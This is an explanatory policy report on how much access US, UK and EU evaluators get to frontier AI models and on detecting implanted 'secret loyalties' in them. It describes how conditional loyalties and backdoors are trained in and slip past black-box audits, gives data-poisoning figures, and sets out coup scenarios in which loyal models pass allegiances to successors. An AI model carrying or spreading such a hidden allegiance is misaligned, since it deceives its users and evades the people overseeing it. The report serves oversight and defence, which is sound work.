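# How deeply government evaluators can examine frontier AI models, and what a search for implanted allegiances would need

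## Levels of model access and what an implanted allegiance is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, and government bodies in the United States and Britain test some of them, mostly for abilities that could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. They test under agreements with the developers, who decide how much of a model the testers may see. Access ranges from typing in prompts and reading the answers to holding a complete copy of the model and examining its inner workings. What a test can find depends a good deal on the level of access. An implanted allegiance would be among the hardest flaws to find. It is a disposition, deliberately trained into a model and concealed, to advance the interests of a particular person or group.

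The American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It had a third name by late October 2026, when FedScoop published *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). That name now heads its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though an assessment listed there still uses the name CAISI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and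 has no permanent director. Two unnamed former officials also told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, but about two weeks later, on 24 November, the center released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The British counterpart, UK AISI, was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its work on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. As part of the change, the institute also gained a new criminal misuse team working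 with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office.

### One prompt, followed through a model

Suppose a user sends a language model the unfinished sentence "The governor's budget is". Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers using a second, much larger set of numbers called the weights, then passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations for "is" also reflect "governor" and "budget".

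Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. A mid-sized model has several billion of them. The model computes activations separately for each input, so changing "governor" to "mayor" in a prompt changes the activations from that word onwards.

After its last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token *i* is then e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), where z_i is the token's score and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the only possible tokens were "balanced", "late" and "reckless", with scores of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation for the next token.

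The user sees only "balanced". An evaluator who can read token probabilities learns from a single run that "reckless" had a 9% chance. An evaluator who sees only text has to estimate that chance by sending the same prompt many times and counting, which is unreliable for rare continuations. A word with a one-in-a-thousand chance has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a hundred runs.

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. A developer might train the model on a few hundred texts that call the governor's budget reckless. For each text, the training software measures the model's error (the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token). It then computes the gradient, which is how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. If a user then sends the original prompt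 again, the model might give "reckless" a probability of 60%. The user can't tell from the answer that anyone has retrained the model. Developers use much the same procedure to make models polite and useful, and someone could also use it to give a model an allegiance.

### From prompts to weights

Descriptions of outside testing often arrange access from shallow to deep, as the table below does. The last column gives the matching category for each kind of access from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the most detailed scheme of this kind.

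| Access | What the evaluator can do | With the example sentence | Category in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Reads "balanced" | Black-box |
| Safeguard-free variant | The same, on a version with refusal training or external filters reduced or removed | Reads "balanced", and gets answers to follow-up questions that the public version would refuse | Black-box |
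| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data and observe how it changes | Trains on budget texts and watches the continuation shift | Grey-box; white-box if the evaluator also sets the training objective |
| Activations | Read the model's intermediate numbers, and perhaps change them | Compares the numbers for "governor" with those for "mayor" | Grey-box if partial; white-box if full |
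| Full weights | Run, inspect and alter the model on the evaluator's own machines | All of the above, apart from any variant the developer keeps back | No category of its own |

Grey-box access, the middle category, means partial access to something beyond the model's outputs. It also covers access to token probabilities. White-box access lets the evaluator read and change activations, gradients and training objectives in full.

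These levels are not strictly ordered by depth. A safeguard-free variant (often called "helpful-only" when it lacks refusal training) answers questions that the public version refuses, which is a large gain for someone measuring what a model knows about pathogens. But the evaluator still sees only text, so this second level is no deeper than the first. Charnock and colleagues also class querying checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, as black-box access. Neither fine-tuning nor access to activations ranks above the other, since a developer could build an interface that offers either one alone.

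Evaluators can do white-box work without possessing a model's weights. As Charnock and colleagues point out, a developer can offer this access through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers, or invite evaluators to work on site. So a government body that never held a model's weights may still have examined it closely. Possession does add independence. A body with its own copy can run what it likes for as long as it likes, without the developer watching, and knows that the model stays the same from one day to the next. A body working through an interface has to trust that the developer connected it to the right model. Yet even a full set of weights doesn't include the training data or a reference checkpoint, which is an earlier or trusted version to compare with the suspect one.

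### Access, information and time

For this reason, Charnock and colleagues say that an evaluator needs information and time as well as access to the model. They divide information into four kinds: what went into the training data, how the developer has configured the model for use, what its internal tests found, and which safety measures it applied. They combine model access, information and time into access levels.

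AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators can query the model, its checkpoints and versions without safeguards, read the model's written reasoning, and switch its input and output filters on and off. They learn which topics the developer kept out of the training data, see the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and receive the developer's assertions about its test results. They have at least 20 business days.

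AL2 adds fine-tuning without filters, control over how the system samples tokens, token probabilities, the safety filters' responses and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests. The minimum time stays the same. AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, control over the training objective, direct access to the filters, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the complete internal test reports. Evaluators get more than 20 business days at this level.

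The authors match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They think developers could provide AL2 today. They call AL3 experimental because, as they read the public record, no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. They acknowledge that developers may have granted more access than they disclosed.

The scheme counts a limited view of activations as grey-box access, but it does not list activations among the things AL2, the grey-box level, provides. They first appear at AL3. An evaluator granted exactly AL2 could retrain a model and read its token probabilities without seeing its activations.

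A more basic limit is that Charnock and colleagues designed the scheme for tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. A search for an allegiance has to find what a model is disposed to do, perhaps only in circumstances the searcher has not thought of, so the advice on when each level of access is enough does not carry over. For example, they suggest that AL1 may suffice for a minor update to an existing model, which is sensible if the worry is a jump in ability. But somebody could add an allegiance in a small round of fine-tuning that leaves every capability score unchanged, and a minor update would be a convenient place to put it. Charnock and colleagues also observe that hidden backdoors are very hard to detect with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset, so giving evaluators more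 information cannot make up for shallow access.

### What counts as an implanted allegiance

Researchers call an implanted allegiance a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having one when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. That actor, called the principal, might be a state, a corporation, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with the motive and the means.

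Not every definition includes the word "intentionally". The abstract of a conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, defines a secretly loyal model only by its effects, as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without disclosure. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, falls between the two definitions. In July 2025 it emerged that the model consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. If that is right, Grok 4 had no implanted allegiance in the stricter sense, though the difference might not have mattered to a user with a political question. An evaluator with access only to the model would struggle to determine intent, since an accident and a plan may produce the same behaviour.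 Evidence of intent is more likely to be in the training data and the records of who changed what, which is another reason to count information as part of access.

The activation condition is the set of circumstances in which an allegiance shows itself. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, give the idea a precise form for the narrow kind. Let *c* be the activation condition and F the set of outputs that favour the principal. Compared with a baseline model that nobody has tampered with, the altered model satisfies

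P_altered(F | c) > P_baseline(F | c), and P_altered(F | not c) ≈ P_baseline(F | not c).

Outputs that favour the principal become more likely only when the condition holds. Suppose the governor in the earlier example is the principal, and the condition is that the reader sits on the committee that votes on the budget. The probability of "balanced" rises to 95% for a committee member but stays at its ordinary 67% for everybody else. An evaluator who never poses as a committee member will see only normal behaviour.

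This differs from a fixed-trigger backdoor, the version of the problem that computer scientists have studied longest. A backdoor of that kind ties one set phrase to one set response. Lamerton and Roger built an example for comparison: on the phrase "I'm getting fed up with this sunset", the model declared its love for a certain politician. The response became fully reliable within about 900 training examples. Their allegiance to the same politician was a more complicated thing. Its activation condition was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would benefit the politician, and the model then encouraged the user to act. No particular words set it off. Training it into a model of the same size took a file of some 60,000 conversations, after which it appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it should. (Both are model organisms, models given a known flaw on purpose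 so that researchers can try out detection methods on them.)

There is no sharp line between the two. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes how loyalties vary in the range of circumstances that activate them and the range of actions the model may then take. A loyalty is narrow on both dimensions if a password makes a coding model insert one specific vulnerability for a foreign intelligence service. It is broad on both if the model looks for a chance to help its principal in every interaction and uses its own judgement about how. Evaluators could not find the broad loyalty by guessing a password, because it would not have one.

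In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank systematic ideological bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, below basic backdoors and well below "sophisticated secret loyalties", because standard evaluations detect it fairly readily. A biased model shows the same slant to everyone who asks. Their example is a model biased in favour of the Chinese Communist Party, so ordinary bias can also serve a particular group. An allegiance differs from such bias because it is concealed, often by a condition that keeps it from showing during tests. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the awareness and agency that a sophisticated loyalty needs, which would let them scheme for a principal across varied situations, but might acquire them soon. Lamerton and Roger's models demonstrate that a narrow loyalty needs neither.

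### Why it matters in a model that a government buys

Governments already depend on frontier models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes them as serving millions of military personnel on classified networks and supporting operational targeting. In a survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 64% of US federal employees reported using AI daily or several times a week. The two authors are mostly concerned with harms that are hard to notice, such as intelligence assessments that consistently underrate an adversary, briefings that favour someone's interests, and code with subtle vulnerabilities. A disloyal official can do such things too, but only in one position, while every copy of a compromised model has the same allegiance.

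Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the gravest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. If AI systems take over enough of this work, whoever commands their loyalty can seize power with far fewer accomplices, despite such refusals. They argue that a hidden loyalty is especially dangerous because a government might give these systems real responsibility while believing that they served the state. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* relays a further scenario from later work by Davidson, in which loyal models that help to develop AI tamper with their successors' training to pass on the allegiance.

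How likely any of this is is a matter of judgement. These works describe no public case of an allegiance deliberately implanted in a deployed frontier model, so the argument for taking the threat seriously rests on laboratory demonstrations and on the number of actors who would have a motive. Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents, and consider poisoned training data the likeliest route. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion weights. An allegiance appears to require more data than a backdoor, since the loyalty to a politician took more than sixty times as much training data as the sunset phrase.

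Who the principal is also affects how far an evaluator can rely on the developer. If a foreign intelligence service has poisoned the training data, the developer is a victim and has every reason to help with the search. If the principal is an executive of the company, the evaluator depends on the suspect's own organisation for access, information and time. If the principal is a political leader, a testing body that answers to that leader is poorly placed to investigate. CAISI's published remit covers only some of these cases. NIST assigns it to assess possible "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, while the items that mention American systems concern their capabilities.

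## What the American and British agreements promise evaluators

The American and British governments both have written agreements with large developers, all of which rest on the developer's consent. Britain has published memoranda in full, but they contain very little about access. The United States has announced its agreements without publishing them, so outsiders can't read any fuller terms they may contain.

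### CAISI's agreements with developers

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

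"Access" could mean anything from a chat window to a copy of the weights, and NIST did not specify. The announcement also uses the word "major" and gives no sign that the institute would receive small updates, in which somebody could hide an allegiance. It is unclear how firmly the companies committed themselves, because a memorandum of understanding usually records intentions and creates no enforceable duties. The British memoranda include a clause to that effect, but outsiders cannot check whether the American ones do without the texts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that the 2024 agreements neither provided for public transparency about testing nor covered every frontier company.

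Those terms may no longer apply. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said that CAISI had renegotiated its previously announced partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name those partnerships, which are most likely the ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, or describe what had changed. CAISI may now be entitled to see more or less of those two companies' models than in 2024.

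The May announcement gives more detail about depth of access than the earlier one. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST wrote that "developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards" to allow a thorough evaluation of capabilities and risks that bear on national security. These are safeguard-free variants, the second of the five levels of access. But NIST was describing a practice, which the agreements may not require. "Frequently" also allows for exceptions, and NIST did not identify the developers or the safeguards. A model with "reduced" safeguards might have its external filters turned off but keep its training to refuse, which would give evaluators much less access than a helpful-only model.

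NIST also wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", meaning computer systems cleared for secret material. Evaluators need these because their questions may be secret. For example, someone testing whether a model can help with a nuclear weapon can't send the most revealing prompts to a company's ordinary servers. The model could instead run on a government machine that holds a copy of the weights, or on a commercial cloud service accredited for secret work, where the government types in prompts and the developer keeps control of the weights. NIST did not describe the arrangement, so the provision could involve the deepest level of access or the shallowest. Even if a government machine held a copy of the weights, evaluators might not have permission to examine the model's internals.

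Officials from elsewhere in government may join these evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. The announcement contains nothing on fine-tuning, activations, weights or training data. That is weak evidence about the agreements themselves, since a press release of a few paragraphs would be unlikely to list such details. NIST also wrote that the agreements were drafted to leave room to respond quickly to advances in AI, so CAISI may be able to ask for deeper access under the existing terms.

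Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces new agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI. Their stated purposes are to test the company's frontier models, assess safeguards and help mitigate risks to national security and public safety. Unlike measuring capabilities, assessing safeguards requires them to be switched on, but it does not require access to the model's internals.

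NIST has not released the text of any of these agreements, and no leaked copy is widely known, though a copy could exist unnoticed in a court file or a response to a freedom-of-information request. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation in May, the same month they were announced. NIST's press release is still on the NIST site.

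### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a second route for the government to see unreleased models, with intelligence and security agencies in the leading role (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a secret test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for sharing the models that do best on it.

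Under the order, a classified benchmarking process first measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" against a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides whether the model has crossed it, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. If it has, the model is a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

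The Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security lead the work. NIST's director has a consulting role through the commerce secretary, and section 3 does not mention CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed Wall Street Journal reporting that some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Transformer later reported that CAISI was nonetheless expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards.

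Developers can refuse to share a model but have no say over its designation, as Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, points out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. In practice the NSA would probably need a developer's help to designate a model that nobody outside the company can use, and the order lets developers approach the government about models still in development. A released model is easier to designate because the agency could test it as any customer might.

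The threshold for covered frontier models is based on hacking ability, which has no necessary connection with whose interests a model serves. A model with middling hacking skill could therefore carry an implanted allegiance and never be covered, even if many officials used it to draft briefings. The order does not prevent evaluators from looking for an allegiance in a model that does qualify, but it does not instruct them to do so.

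How deeply evaluators can examine a model again depends on what "access" means. The order adds that access must be subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A restriction on use could matter as much as the kind of access, because evaluators might have the weights on their own machine and still lack permission to fine-tune the model or record its activations. A nondisclosure rule could also keep their findings from the public, including the model's users. The Congressional Research Service expected that companies taking part might face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of adversarial tests. Answers would give evaluators some of the information they need alongside access, but the order does not require companies to provide them.

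The review window is short for a deep examination. At its longest, it lasts 30 days, which include only 20 to 22 weekdays before holidays are subtracted. That barely covers the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend for sending prompts alone. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, or about 64 weekdays. Trump rejected that draft shortly before a planned signing ceremony, saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, defended the change by saying that companies could now take part without delaying their releases. This matters in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that expects a long delay can stay out. But it also means that the review has to fit the release schedule, even if evaluators find something late in the window.

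The order also rules out reading section 3 as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Companies may still feel pressure to cooperate, even though the scheme is voluntary. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, in the month of the order, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they returned. A developer that has watched this happen may give evaluators deeper access than the order calls for.

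The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the arrangement could fail: developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on the NSA's double role. The agency's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and nobody outside has the position or the expertise to catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already work in secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. Their independence would also be useful in a search for an implanted allegiance, especially if the suspected principal were someone in government.

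### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The voluntary framework, due on 1 August, was supposed to provide the details that the order left open. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that the framework was complete by the deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, so outsiders had expected to read it. The official replied that the government does not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because it is unclassified.

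Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies went through the framework with officials in Washington on 4 August. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework remained unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, listed what remained unknown about it, including which models it covers.

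Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Various officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the reviews. During review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employee access. The government also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they meant to release.

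This last preference both helps and hinders a search for an allegiance. Evaluators should examine a late version, because an early one would miss any allegiance added in the final rounds of training. But they would also want an early version as a reference checkpoint, which they won't have if the company hands over only the nearly finished model. None of the reported terms gives them the training data or a way to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company later releases.

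The storage rules are the strongest hint of how deep the access goes. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took the limits on employees to mean that a company's staff would be restricted in using their model while the government reviewed it. Such rules would make it harder for an insider to alter the model during the review. They might also mean that the government takes custody of a copy. But a high-security environment could just as well be the developer's own data centre, with officials connecting to it, and the reports leave this unclear.

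Leaving out open-weight models matters less for access, since anyone can download and examine them after release. But as Nolan pointed out, it excludes the Chinese models that worry US officials most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. CAISI's separate remit to look for backdoors in foreign systems partly makes up for this.

### CAISI stops reporting in public

About a week after Trump signed the order, the public also lost its best official source on CAISI's work, the center's public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had directed the center to pause these reports while the government put the order into effect. The sources expected CAISI to continue its evaluations internally and keep working with other agencies. Transformer reported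 in July that the administration had stopped the center from publishing its assessments, and two sources told it that testing and research continued.

Published evaluations often include some description of the model the evaluators received, such as whether its safeguards were on. Without these reports, outsiders must rely largely on what developers choose to publish. So from June 2026 onwards, a lack of public evidence that CAISI had deep access to a model is an especially poor reason to think that it did not.

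### The White House Accord

In its next public move, the government asked companies to examine themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of all kinds. Unlike the framework, the accord is public, because Trump posted it on Truth Social.

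Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members should oversee the whole arrangement. Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions testing by CAISI, the NSA or any other government body, and neither do the officials and executives Basu quotes.

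Monitoring a model's alignment, meaning whether it is disposed to act as its developers intend, comes closer to a search for an allegiance than anything in the order. But the company does the monitoring itself, and the external auditor assesses the company's controls. An auditor might do that by reading documents and interviewing staff, without ever running the model. This could help somewhat if an outsider had poisoned the training data, since good controls might catch it. If the principal were a senior executive, the auditor would be checking controls that the executive could influence, and the audit's value would depend largely on how independent the board committee was.

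Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of making its measures law. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

### The British memoranda

Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are public on gov.uk. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed all three. They mostly cover public services, scientific research and economic growth, with short passages about UK AISI.

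DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) was published on 14 February, in the week the institute took its present name. Under it, the parties "will continue their research collaboration" through Anthropic's partnership with the institute, to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and work to mitigate those risks, but the memorandum does not promise access to any model.

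The agreement with OpenAI is worded even more loosely. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 21 July, provides for collaboration that "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute. The expansion could include "a new technical information sharing programme" and joint safety research. Information about how OpenAI trained a model could be very helpful in a search for implanted allegiances, but the programme's stated subject is "evolving model capabilities and risks". The memorandum does not entitle the institute to training data or to a model.

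Only the agreement with Google DeepMind mentions access for the institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December, says the company will be "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". It also promises a fuller exchange of technical information about what frontier models can do and how they affect the world. The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature.

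"Priority" suggests a place near the front of the queue. "Technical" is harder to interpret, and the memorandum does not define it. Elsewhere, the memorandum gives British scientists "priority access" to Google DeepMind's scientific models and tools, so the extra word may mean that the institute gets something beyond what an ordinary user gets. That could be a model variant without safeguards or a view of activations, but it could equally be an account with higher usage limits, which would satisfy the wording without revealing anything about the model's internals. The wording does not require a company to give the institute the model's weights, nor does it prevent a company from doing so.

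None of the three memoranda is legally binding. Each also leaves binding agreements between the parties unaffected, so separate contracts may set out access in more detail. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI suggest this, since both mention an existing partnership with the institute without describing its terms. The institute may therefore have received more access than the memoranda describe. They do show how little the companies have publicly committed to, which no one can establish for CAISI's agreements.

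All three memoranda also contain language to keep the collaboration separate from the government's purchasing decisions. This precaution makes sense because they also explore using the companies' products in public services, so a government may already be relying on a model when it finds an allegiance in it.

### The agreements against the five levels

In the table, "promised" means that a public text or an official announcement provides for the access. The bare word "access" counts as a promise of black-box access, since that is about the least an evaluator could have. "Not mentioned" means that the text is public and the published wording or accounts of it contain no such provision. "Undisclosed" means that the terms are known only through announcements or press reports that leave unclear whether the access is provided for.

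| Agreement or policy | Black-box | Safeguard-free variant | Fine-tuning | Activations | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI (2024, since renegotiated) | Promised | Undisclosed; NIST describes it as frequent practice among developers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | Promised | Undisclosed; NIST describes it as frequent practice among developers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
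| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Promised, if the developer takes part | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Voluntary framework (August 2026) | Promised, if the developer takes part | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Not mentioned for government bodies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
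| UK with Anthropic (February 2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UK with OpenAI (July 2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UK with Google DeepMind (December 2025) | Promised, as "priority technical access" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UK AISI with Microsoft (May 2026) | Promised | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

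## What laws and bills entitle governments to see

A developer can refuse to give CAISI or UK AISI access to its models without breaking any law. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that refuses. Members of the US Congress have proposed comparable powers, but none of these proposals has become law, and Britain still relies on agreements with developers.

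### How the EU can demand access

The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models, and its powers build up in steps. If a former employee reported that someone at a company had trained its model to favour a certain politician, the office could start by requesting documents. *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act lets the Commission request the documentation developers must keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. This documentation describes the training data but doesn't include the data themselves. Each request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

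If the answers were inadequate, the office could examine the model. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows this on two grounds, after the office consults a board of member state representatives. The office may check a developer's compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. An allegiance in a model with millions of users would plausibly qualify, but neither ground mentions hidden loyalties, and a developer might dispute that it does. The panel is now planning work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. An allegiance fits best under manipulation among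 these topics.

The office can also appoint independent experts to do the examining. Before appointing them, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with the developer, and whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert only by giving reasons why the person fails the Act's criteria.

If the examination found something serious, *Article 93* (European Commission edition) would let the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also make a developer's own promises binding. Fines for non-compliance can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't let officials seize a model, so a company willing to pay the fine could in principle keep the model closed to them.

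### Whether the power reaches weights and activations

Article 92 refers to access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights, which would have been a serious gap, because whatever a language model has learned, including any allegiance, is in its weights. The source code contains the instructions for training or running the model, and the same code can run an honest model or a disloyal one.

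The European Commission filled the gap on 20 July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may now request access to the weights and the machines that host the model, as well as the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Its requests may extend to every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The table compares this wording with what a search for an implanted allegiance might use.

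| What evaluators might want | How the EU rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Black-box access | Named, as access through programming interfaces |
| Safeguard-free variant | Not named; "internal access" or employee-level access could cover it |
| Fine-tuning | Not named; possible for anyone with working access to the weights |
| Activations | Not named; inspecting the "system state" most naturally includes them |
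| Full weights | Named |
| Source code | Named |
| Training data | Not named in the access rules; an information request or employee-level access could reach them |
| Reference checkpoint | Not named; employee-level access could cover it |

On paper, then, the Commission can get as much access as a search would need. But the rules say that access "may include" these things, and any request must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. An official who wanted the weights to test a model's knowledge of pathogens might struggle to explain why prompts were not enough. The request is easier to justify in a search for a concealed disposition, because prompts are poorly suited to finding one. The rules also don't specify who would hold the weights, so "access to model weights" could mean a copy on the Commission's machines or a supervised session on the developer's.

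Two further provisions would help if the suspect worked for the company. The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging that could record the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. An executive who had implanted an allegiance could not then read the evaluators' prompts and work out how close they were to finding it. Developers must also ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation, which should rule out a slow connection or a tight cap on queries. Neither provision proves that the evaluators are testing the model customers use, but evaluators with access to the hosting infrastructure could check this themselves.

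### The code of practice and its 20 business days

A different document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers the access that developers give to evaluators they choose. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the Act's obligations. Its safety chapter commits signatories to test their most capable models for systemic risks and, in most cases, to bring in independent outside evaluators. These evaluators should have appropriate access and information, and enough time, usually at least 20 business days.

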